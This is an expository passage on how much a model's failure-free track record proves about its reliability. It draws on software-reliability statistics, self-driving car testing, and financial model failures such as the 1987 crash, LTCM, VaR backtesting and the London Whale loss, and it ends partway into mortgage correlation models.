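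Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayes' theorem. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer has almost no prior information about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For a 50% chance of another billion, the program must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

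A strong prior belief that a program is reliable can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer reaches 50% only by starting with a 46% belief that the program would last that long, so the test adds four percentage points.

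Finding and fixing faults improves a program less and less as testing goes on, because testers find the faults that show up most often first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still run for years without failing.

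Some complex software turns out to be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But it took extensive use of a great many switches to show this, and nobody could have shown it before they went into service.

The two researchers returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). They kept their main conclusion but rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts about such tests are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

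A consumer credit model doesn't have to be as reliable as a flight control system. But a bank that uses eight years of data to judge the risk of a once-in-fifty-years failure has the same problem as the aircraft engineers, because its record is much shorter than the average time between failures.

### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are between these two cases. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

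That is the shortest possible demonstration. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the 95% level. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years. (Fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars.)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a partial remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, to RAND's case. Engineers usually know something about a car's safety before it reaches the road, but they can seldom justify an exact probability for every possible death rate. With this method, they need only a statement they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

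In this case the worst prior gives a 90% chance that the car just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly deadlier than a human driver. To get from 90% to 95% confidence, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so the clean record must be about 2.1 times as probable for the safer car as for the deadlier one. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a record that the safer car had a 99% chance of achieving and the deadlier one a 47% chance.

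The engineers therefore need 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. If they had started with only 10% confidence that the car meets its design goal, they would need 476 million. The reduction depends entirely on whether they can justify starting with 90% confidence, and no number of failure-free miles could support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal.

A bank could make the same calculation. If it had good reason to be 90% confident that its credit model fails at most once in 200 years, it would need about 21 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 4% a year.

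### Five assumptions behind a track record

A forecast based on any of these formulas depends on five assumptions: the model is the same version as before, it operates in the same conditions, its uses are independent trials, people notice its failures, and nobody adapts to it.

A system's past record is weaker evidence about a new version, even when everyone expects the new version to be better. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if engineers are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing to support the same claim. If they are 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles of its own. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than A needed from the start. This is because the calculation for A began with 90% confidence that it met its design goal,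 while the calculation for B relies only on the weaker comparison with A.

The bank retrains its credit model every year, so on a strict reading the current model has a record of eleven months. Users of large language models may not even know which version they have, because suppliers can update the models without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

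Changes in operating conditions can make most of a record irrelevant. Suppose 20,000 of the million past applicants were self-employed, and the sales department now wants to lend mainly to self-employed people. For them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20,000, which is 50 times as high as the bound for all applicants. If no self-employed person had applied, the record would give no bound for them. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that there was no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

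When trials are not independent, the bank has fewer of them than it thinks, and it may also overrate its backups. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, because some inputs are hard for both. Engineers could test the pair for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and believe it is a thousand times safer than it is.

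In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of the same program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A bank that relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors should therefore check whether both were trained on the same data.

Unnoticed failures also loosen the bound. If staff notice a fraction d of failures, n uses without a noticed failure give an upper bound of 3/(n × d). If they notice one failure in five, the bound is five times as high. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, such as the bank refusing someone who would have repaid, the record sets no limit on how often it happens.

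Vague records can mislead assessors even when staff notice every failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason, and some logs record only that it failed, not how. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed at all. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

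People who adapt to a model can make its past failure rate meaningless. Suppose the credit model wrongly approves a combination of answers that honest applicants give once in a million applications. Its record will be nearly spotless until a dishonest broker discovers the combination, and after that its failure rate will depend on how often the broker uses it. Similarly, a million ordinary conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence of how it would respond to someone who spends a week looking for a way around its safeguards. Staff adapt too, for example when loan officers stop checking a score that has usually been right.

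### Where experience is strong evidence

A useful record can build up quickly for failures that happen often. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need 12.5 years to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, but only two months for reported injuries and one month for reported crashes. This assumes that no injuries or crashes occur in that time. Real cars will have some, and measuring the injury and crash rates to within 20% would take the same fleet two to six years.

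Suppose the bank introduces a model that reads applicants' income from their payslips. At launch, reviewers fear that it may misread 4% of payslips. Staff then check a random sample of 2,000 by hand and find 20 errors, or 1%. The true rate is probably between about 0.6% and 1.5%. This result is more than a hundred trillion times as likely at an error rate of 1% as at 4%. By comparison, ten years without a disaster were only 1.09 times as likely under one reviewer's estimate of the disaster risk as under the other's.

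The payslip record is so informative because the errors are common enough to count, a person can recognise each one, and each costs little enough for the bank to learn from them. If the payslip model had a high rating mainly because nobody knew its error rate, the bank should lower the rating. It should still keep checking a small sample, in case employers start using a new payslip format.

After backtesting the credit model on many thousands of loans, the bank should know a lot about the model's everyday accuracy and could reasonably spend less time checking it. But the same loans are poor evidence about the failure that would cost $40 million, particularly if the period they cover didn't include a recession.

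A bank can also let the possible loss grow only as the evidence does. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on introducing self-driving cars in stages, where each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger deployment. A bank could similarly cap a new model at $50 million of loans and raise the cap as repayments come in. The credit model's portfolio quadrupled to $800 million without such a plan, so the amount at stake may have grown faster than the evidence.

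### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

All of these calculations are based only on whether the model works or fails. People who understand its internal workings can sometimes predict a failure that has never happened.

The trees in a gradient boosting model sort applicants by thresholds, such as whether their debts exceed 40% of their income. Suppose nobody in the training data had debts above 60% of income. The model then has no threshold above 60%, so it gives an applicant with debts of 90% the same score as an otherwise identical applicant with debts of 60%. An analyst who knows this can predict that the model will underestimate the risk of very indebted applicants. Before any of them apply, the bank can arrange for a loan officer to handle their applications. A million decisions without a failure on less indebted people would not have revealed the problem.

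Engineers use knowledge of this kind when they test a beam with ten tonnes to show that it will hold five. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, this reasoning seldom works for software, because a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Software designers can instead keep the critical part small and separate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence in a self-driving car could come from a simple safety system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

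Designers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear industry guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For the bank, a limit on total lending through the model would provide similar protection, as long as the limit does not depend on the model's output.

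Evidence that a fault is absent also differs from evidence that failures are rare. A program that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times in a million. But if engineers have checked the design and are 95% confident that it doesn't contain a certain fault, their confidence doesn't shrink as the program gets more use, because a fault that doesn't exist can't cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that assessors should recognise evidence that a fault is absent separately, especially for systems with long lives.

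People can be wrong about a mechanism. A mathematical proof about a program applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The bank could collect such figures for its own model. The analyst would write down the expected error for very indebted applicants, and the bank would then approve a few small loans to them and compare the prediction with the repayments.

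## Trading models that failed after years of use

Several times since the 1980s, banks and investment funds have relied on a model through years of good results and then lost billions within days or months. Officials and scholars have closely examined four of these cases: the stock market crash of October 1987, the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, the failure of banks' risk forecasts in 2007 and 2008, and JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss in 2012. These cases call for the same questions a committee should ask about the credit model: what the method depended on, what the good years seemed to prove, which safety margins shrank during those years, what went wrong, and how much of it someone could have foreseen.

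### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

A pension fund with $100 million of shares might want to limit its losses to 10%. It can do this by buying a put option, a contract that pays out when prices fall below an agreed level. In the 1980s it was hard to buy options large and long-lasting enough for a pension fund, so financial firms offered a substitute called portfolio insurance. They used option theory to calculate how much a fund should sell at each price level to get roughly the same protection. The fund usually sold stock index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the market falls.

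Suppose share prices typically vary by 15% a year. Ignoring interest, the fund would start by selling futures against 22% of its shares. It would raise that to 47% after a 10% fall in prices and to 76% after a 20% fall, then buy futures back when prices recovered. Selling after falls and buying after rises would cost about $2 million over a year in this example, roughly the price of the option.

The schedule works only if prices move in small steps and someone is always willing to buy. If prices dropped 23% before the fund could trade, its futures would still cover only 22% of its shares. It would lose about $18 million, instead of its planned maximum of $12 million, which included hedging costs.

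Portfolio insurance also works better when one fund uses it than when many do. For every $10 billion of shares insured this way, a 10% fall in the market requires about $2.3 billion of further sales. The seller of a real option was paid in advance to bear the loss, but no one has agreed to buy the shares that insured funds need to sell.

The years before the crash gave users little reason to worry about this. Gould (1988), a US Treasury official, told Congress that daily volatility had been moderate to low from 1983 to 1986, while the futures market was growing rapidly. A fund that insured its shares in 1984 would have seen its hedge adjust smoothly and cheaply, which was good evidence of how the hedge worked on ordinary days. But a fund that trusted its hedge had less reason to keep money in cash or bonds, so this good experience could lead it to hold more shares than it would otherwise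 have risked. According to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, portfolio insurance had become very popular by the time of the crash.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 23%. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, called it by far the biggest one-day drop in US stock market history. The GAO (1988), which audits the US government, put the loss over the first 19 days of October at 34%, or almost $1 trillion. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, says the crash severely impaired trading, so portfolio insurers had the most trouble selling on the day their schedules required them to sell the most.

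Whether portfolio insurance caused the crash is less clear. *Stock Market Crashes* (Boston Fed, 1993) describes the cascade theory, which was perhaps the most widely held view. In this theory, an initial fall in share prices led portfolio insurers to sell futures, which pushed futures below the value of the shares they represented. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. Share prices fell again, and portfolio insurers had to sell more.

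The CFTC (1988), the US regulator of futures markets, replied that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. It thought the cascade explained at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment was a result of the general fall in prices, not its cause. The CFTC had an interest in the reputation of the markets it regulated, but its doubts are consistent with the sharp fall in shares in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance most likely sped up a fall that had other causes.

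Much of the danger to users could have been foreseen. The option theory behind the method explicitly assumed continuous trading. A firm selling portfolio insurance could also have added up what its clients would have to sell after a 10% fall and compared the total with a normal day's trading. No single client could have done this calculation for the whole market, even after another five years of good results.

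Option traders learned from the crash to put a relatively higher price on options that pay out only after a large fall. The standard Black–Scholes formula calculates an option's price from several inputs, including a single figure for volatility. Traders can also run it backwards to find the volatility that would justify a market price. Before the crash, different options on the same US share index gave roughly the same volatility. Since then, the options that pay out only after a large fall have given higher figures than others, and a graph of the figures forms a slope or curve that traders call the volatility smile.

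The difference in price is large for a one-year option that pays out only if the index falls by more than 20%. Again ignoring interest, the formula gives a price of about 40 cents per $100 of shares at 15% volatility and about $2.27 at 25%. A trader who charges the higher price for this option, while still using 15% for others, is correcting the formula where it is known to be wrong.

Traders kept using the formula, and it is much more familiar now than it was in 1987. They learned which options it underprices and began charging more for them. This is understanding in the strict sense, although nobody can use it to predict when the next crash will come. Experience with the failure made traders more careful about pricing those options and let them carry on as before elsewhere.

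### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had run a famously profitable bond trading group at Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on option pricing. The fund looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had diverged.

One trade involved the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell, which shared the income of a single group in a fixed 60:40 ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares were about 8% more expensive than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares, borrowed and sold Royal Dutch shares, and waited for the gap to close. The profit on such a gap is small, so the fund used borrowed money to increase the return.

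The strategy depended on holding each position until the gap closed, however much it widened first, and on the positions not all losing money at once. According to *Arbitrage*, a chapter of MacKenzie's 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the partners estimated the risk of simultaneous losses from five years of data, which gave correlations of 0.1 or less between the fund's positions. To be safe, they also ran the calculations with a correlation of about 0.3.

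A simplified calculation shows how much this figure matters. If a fund holds n equal positions, each with a standard deviation of s, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

LTCM had 13 major positions in August 1998. If each had the same standard deviation, s, the portfolio's standard deviation would be 5.3s at a correlation of 0.1 between positions, 7.7s at 0.3 and 11.1s at 0.7. The partners' cautious choice of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would therefore have raised the estimated risk by 45%. Correlations reached about 0.7 during the crisis, which would have raised the risk by another 43%.

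Until then, results had been better than the partners' estimates. Investors earned 19.9% after fees in the eleven months the fund operated in 1994, 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. The partners had told investors to expect the fund's value to vary by about 20% a year, and their risk model predicted 14.5%, but the actual variation was 11%. Anyone judging by experience would have concluded that the model was too cautious.

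Several margins shrank while this record built up. In 1997 investors earned just under 20%, and at the end of the year LTCM returned $2.7 billion to them, which reduced its capital from $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund apparently did not reduce its positions to match. If assets stayed at $125 billion, assets per dollar of capital would have risen from about $17 to about $26, and the same loss on those assets would have used up a share of capital more than 50% larger.

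The fund's lenders and trading partners also became less careful. The Working Group, made up of the heads of the main US financial authorities, found that these firms accepted very little information about LTCM's risks because of the standing of the fund's partners, its "impressive track record" and the profits to be made from dealing with it. Competition for hedge fund business had also loosened the terms on collateral, the assets a borrower hands over as security. In many cases banks asked for no collateral against possible future losses. The lenders, then, relied on the fund's good record instead of checks that might have shown them how much it was risking.

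On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt and devalued the rouble. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened. On 21 August the fund lost $550 million in a day. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital.

The risk model's 14.5% a year corresponds to about 4.2% a month, so the August loss was more than ten times a typical monthly movement. In the simplified calculation, higher correlations raise the monthly figure only from 4.2% to about 6%, so individual positions must also have moved much further than LTCM had assumed.

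LTCM could still have survived August. But when news of the losses spread, other traders avoided whatever they believed the fund owned, and its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could. Index options were hard to price, and the trading partners had an interest in choosing the prices least favourable to LTCM. MacKenzie reports that this cost the fund around $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The New York Fed hosted the talks because it feared that a sudden collapse would disrupt markets around the world.

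Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, treats the fund's failure mainly as an error in measuring risk. LTCM relied on a short history, concentrated its risks, and used the same table of variances and correlations to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Using one table for both is dangerous even if its estimates are right on average, because a fund looking for positions with a high return and low measured risk will tend to pick those whose risk the data understate. A check based on the same data can't reveal the mistake.

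MacKenzie puts more weight on imitation. The partners had often built their own models, knew they were approximations and added safety factors. But the fund's profits had become famous, and other traders copied its trades or found the same ones independently. As a result, the same owners held many assets that had little in common economically. MacKenzie calls these shared holdings a "superportfolio". In July 1998 Salomon's new owners closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold off positions that many others also held. After the Russian default, traders with losses sold too, which lowered prices and caused further losses for everyone with similar positions.

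To test this explanation, MacKenzie compares markets where LTCM had different positions. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed interest rate in a swap, a contract to exchange interest payments, and the yield on a similar government bond. A general rush to safety should widen it in every country. Forced selling by LTCM and its imitators should widen it most where they would lose from a wider spread. MacKenzie's averages, in hundredths of a percentage point, fit the second pattern:

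| Market | LTCM's position | June–July 1998 | September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lost if the spread widened | 41 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | Lost if the spread widened | 52 | 92 |
| France | Gained if the spread widened | 17 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 |

The evidence has weaknesses. It covers only four countries, and the prices came from JWM Partners, the LTCM partners' next fund. MacKenzie's main interviewees also included former LTCM partners, who would probably rather blame the crisis on imitators than on their own poor measurement of risk. MacKenzie notes that JWM held a broadly similar portfolio and came through the September 2001 market shock unharmed, when far fewer traders held such positions. But JWM was also smaller and borrowed less than LTCM, so excessive borrowing by LTCM would explain the difference equally well.

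Beunza and Stark, in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, suggest another way arbitrageurs can all make the same error. Traders use their models to infer what rivals think and check their own views against those inferences. If enough of them overlook the same problem, each trader takes the others' positions as a sign that there is none. A bank that is reassured by its competitors' use of gradient boosting could make the same mistake.

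Jorion's account and MacKenzie's are compatible, but they differ on whether a longer track record would have helped. It would have if the main problem was a short history. If the main problem was imitation, even fifty years of data might not have revealed the danger, because the imitators were new. LTCM's success attracted them, so that success was changing the conditions in which the fund traded.

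Some of this was visible in advance. LTCM knew that investors might rush to safety, and it required its own investors to commit their money for three years so that it could wait out such a period. It tested its portfolio against events such as a stock market crash and a default by Italy. The partners also knew that arbitrageurs who held similar positions would create some correlation between those positions. The Working Group points out that the fund had diversified across markets but hardly at all across strategies, since most of its positions would lose money if investors became more cautious. An outsider with a list of the positions could have seen this without any statistics. But nobody had a full list of what the imitators held, and few of LTCM's lenders had seen a full list of the fund's own positions.

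The price gap between Royal Dutch and Shell grew to 17% during the crisis and disappeared in 2001. LTCM had correctly predicted that the gap would close but overestimated how long it could afford to wait.

### Value at risk and the Basel traffic light

LTCM measured its overall risk with value at risk (VaR), which was already standard at large banks. A one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means that a bank expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show whether the loss on such a day would be $51 million or $5 billion.

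Banks usually calculate VaR from past market data. In the most common method, historical simulation, a bank works out what each day's price changes over the last few years would do to its current positions, then ranks the results. The forecast therefore depends on the future resembling that period.

In the 1990s, supervisors began to let banks base their capital requirements on VaR, subject to a test of the model's record. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, set out the rule in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, a bank counts the exceptions in about the last 250 trading days, which are days when its loss was larger than its VaR. An accurate 99% model should have two or three. Supervisors use the count to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone and set a multiplier for the bank's capital.

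| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In simplified form, a bank's required capital is its average ten-day VaR multiplied by this number. If that average is $100 million, the bank needs $300 million in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, but the increase is normally automatic in the red zone.

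The Committee knew that a year of data can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. It calculated that an accurate model has an 89% chance of being in the green zone. A model whose VaR is so low that losses exceed it on 2% of days still has a 44% chance. If losses exceed it on 3% of days, the chance is 13%. These figures assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

The rule limited how far a clean record could reduce a bank's multiplier. A bank with no exceptions had the same multiplier as a bank with four, and no record could bring the multiplier below three. This limit was sensible because it kept a safety margin however good the results were.

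Calm markets could still reduce a bank's capital requirement by lowering its VaR. Once an old crisis drops out of the data, the same positions produce a lower VaR. If VaR halves and the multiplier stays at three, the requirement halves too. MacKenzie notes that permission to use VaR models had already generally lowered banks' requirements.

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) used confidential daily data from five large US banks to test the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts. Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded their VaR, which was on average about twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. One reason was that banks counted fees and interest in their daily results but left them out of VaR, so steady fee income could cover a trading loss. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that this could hide problems with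 a model.

During the financial crisis, losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7% and 4% of days at three of the banks. At the other two the figures were 5% and 10%. Over 250 days, 10% means 25 exceptions, far into the red zone. The exceptions also came in clusters, because the banks took months to adjust their VaR to the new conditions. (The ratings of mortgage securities, for which some used a formula called the Gaussian copula, are a separate story.)

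Over the whole period, before and during the crisis, the exception rate at four of the five banks was statistically indistinguishable from the intended 1%. This average hid forecasts that were far too high for several years and then far too low. A model's long record can therefore look accurate overall even if the model fails in a crisis, when its forecasts matter most.

Banks that used the same technique got different results. Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation. Two of them were among the three that did better in the crisis, and one was among the two that did badly. A supervisor rating the banks by technique would have given all three the same rating. How quickly each bank's VaR responded to changing markets mattered more than its technique.

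O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a simple statistical model that gives more weight to recent price swings. During the crisis, it had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. But it overreacted to large one-day losses, and because it used only a bank's total profits and losses, it could not show which positions were risky. A bank could have run such a model beside its main one as an inexpensive warning.

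Berkowitz and O'Brien had already found the same pattern at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000, in a 2002 study that O'Brien and Szerszen summarise. The banks' VaR was too cautious on the whole, but exceptions clustered after the Russian default. The Basel Committee had written in 1996 that no VaR model could be immune to shifts in how markets behave. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, Jorion (2009) attributes some of the failures to dangers that firms knew about but couldn't measure well, such as being unable to sell. However, he thinks models failed in 2008 largely because of changes in regulation and market structure that hardly anyone had foreseen.

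Some critics think VaR makes crises worse, because a bank whose VaR rises may have to sell, which makes prices more volatile and raises VaR further. MacKenzie considers this a possible factor in 1998 and notes that Jorion disputes it. The five banks' figures from 2007 and 2008 give Jorion some support, because their VaR rose too slowly to force much immediate selling.

The Basel rules still include backtesting, though the Committee has replaced the 1996 document. The pattern has returned in a milder form. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article on the news site Risk.net, counted at most seven exceptions a quarter across about three dozen US banks between mid-2020 and autumn 2021, then between 10 and 30 a quarter until early 2023. By then, banks had used VaR for about thirty years.

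### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, had built up positions so large that they moved the market, and other traders called him the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, treats the episode as a case history of both risk and abuses. JPMorgan knew value at risk (VaR), an estimate of potential losses, well, but the version it used for these trades was new.

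The positions belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had a VaR limit. According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office exceeded that limit four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which immediately appeared to halve its VaR without the office having to sell anything. The bank later discovered that it had implemented the new model badly and returned to the old one.

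One of the mistakes was a spreadsheet formula that divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the changes looked half as large as they were. Twenty years of experience with VaR at many banks could not have revealed this mistake.

Halving the VaR figure removed a control when it was most needed. Demos, a US advocacy group that was highly critical of the bank, argues that JPMorgan rushed the model into use to stop the warnings, and that the traders then took on more risk to recover their losses. The Chief Investment Office also disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the first quarter of 2012. A correct VaR model would therefore probably not have prevented the whole loss, since people who ignored other limits might have ignored the VaR limit too.

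Backtesting would have found the error slowly. If daily results follow a normal distribution and the VaR is half what it should be, losses exceed it on about 12% of days. Even a test of this portfolio alone would have taken about two months, on average, to reach five of these exceptions and four months to reach ten. Backtesting also can't count losses that nobody records, and Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports from the Senate inquiry that managers pressed traders to understate their losses by some $660 million over several months.

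Demos points out that good practice is to run a new model beside the old one for several months and investigate the differences, a simpler check that was available from the start. When VaR suddenly halved while positions stayed the same, someone should at least have asked which model was wrong, but the people best placed to ask also benefited from the lower figure.

The bank's supervisor, the OCC, also missed the warning. Mother Jones reports that JPMorgan had sent the OCC records showing the bank had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times. OCC officials told a Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One of them agreed that the new VaR figures should have been a red flag.

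By April 2013 JPMorgan was using at least its fourth value-at-risk (VaR) model for these positions since January 2012, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news report republished by the advocacy group Better Markets. A committee that rated VaR as a single familiar technique would have recorded decades of use and missed the changes between models.

### Models that never had an inquiry

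People investigated these four cases because the losses were large. They rarely investigate a model that worked for twenty years and was then retired. The cases show that a model can fail after years of good results, but they can't show how often this happens or whether familiar models fail more or less often than new ones.

Suppose banks use 900 familiar models and 100 new ones. Over ten years, 2% of the familiar models and 6% of the new ones fail badly, which makes 18 failures of familiar models and six of new ones. Familiar models account for three-quarters of the failures, even though each is only a third as likely to fail as a new one. Someone who read the inquiry reports on all 24 failures could easily conclude that familiarity was the problem.

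Inquiries into causes have a similar weakness. Investigators search for warning signs after a failure and usually find some, such as a breached limit or a reduced safety margin. Firms that avoided disaster may have had the same signs, but no one went through their records. A hedge fund that returned capital to its investors in 1997 and then did well would have seemed efficient. O'Brien and Szerszen's study is less open to this objection because it followed the same banks through good years and bad. But it covers only five large banks, and two of them had losses heavy enough to dominate some of the results.

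Whether a fund counts as a success for comparison depends on the end date chosen. JWM Partners came through September 2001 well but closed in 2009 after heavy losses in the financial crisis.

To assess whether experience makes models safer, a bank would need a list of every model it has used, including retired ones, with each model's age, rating, amount of use and failures. It could then compare the failure rates of old and new models of similar complexity and purpose. Most large banks already keep an inventory of their models, so much of the work would be keeping the old entries they now delete.

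## Mortgage credit models before the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, US lenders and rating agencies relied on two kinds of model to judge mortgages. Default models estimated how likely each borrower was to stop paying, much as the owner's credit model does. Correlation models estimated how many borrowers might stop paying at once, because the safety of mortgage-backed securities depended on that number. Both kinds went badly wrong after years of good results.

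### Why a senior tranche depends on correlation

A lender can pool several thousand mortgages and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments. This is called securitisation. The bank arranging the sale usually divides the claims into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order.

Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of mortgages. The lowest tranche, of $80 million, takes the first losses and earns the most interest. The middle or "mezzanine" tranche, of $120 million, starts to lose money once the lowest is gone. The senior tranche, of $800 million, loses nothing until the pool has lost $200 million.

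Suppose also that 5% of the loans default on average and that a defaulted loan pays back nothing. The average loss is then $50 million. If borrowers defaulted independently of each other, a large pool would almost never lose much more than that. But borrowers depend on the same economy and housing market, so they tend to default at the same time.

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist working on corporate loans, found a simple way to describe this between 1987 and 1991, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*. In what modellers now call the one-factor form, each borrower has a hidden score:

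score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

A borrower's score combines M, the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Z, the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A borrower defaults if the score is below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ. If ρ is zero, the economy makes no difference, and if ρ is one, either everyone defaults or nobody does.

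In a large pool, individual luck averages out. For a given M, the share of loans that default is therefore

N((−1.645 − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ))

where N(x) is the chance that a normal variable is below x. The economy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worse than M = −3.09. Putting that value into the formula gives N(−0.98), or 16% of loans, at a correlation of 0.05, and N(0.06), or 52%, at 0.30.

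| | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of loans defaulting | 5% | 5% |
| Share in a typical (median) outcome | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Share in the 1-in-1,000 bad outcome | 16% | 52% |
| Senior tranche's loss in that outcome | None | About $320 million |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses anything | About 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 23 |

The two pools have the same average default rate, but only one of them supports a safe senior tranche.

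Vasicek's model covered a single period. Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, modelled how long each borrower would survive before defaulting. He proposed estimating each survival time from market prices, such as bond prices, and then joining the estimates with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Actuaries were already using copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying. The Gaussian copula links survival times through correlated normal variables, so Vasicek's model is a version of it.

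### What calm years can measure

Suppose an analyst has eight years of data on pools of 10,000 loans, and about 2.5% defaulted each year. In a pool that size, chance would usually move the yearly rate by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, so the analyst knows the default rate in these conditions very well.

But at least two explanations fit the data. The average default rate could be about 2.5%, with a correlation of 0.05. Or it could be 5%, with a correlation of 0.30, because a typical year would still have a default rate of 2.5% and a few terrible years would raise the average. In a one-in-a-thousand year, about 10% of loans would default under the first explanation and 52% under the second.

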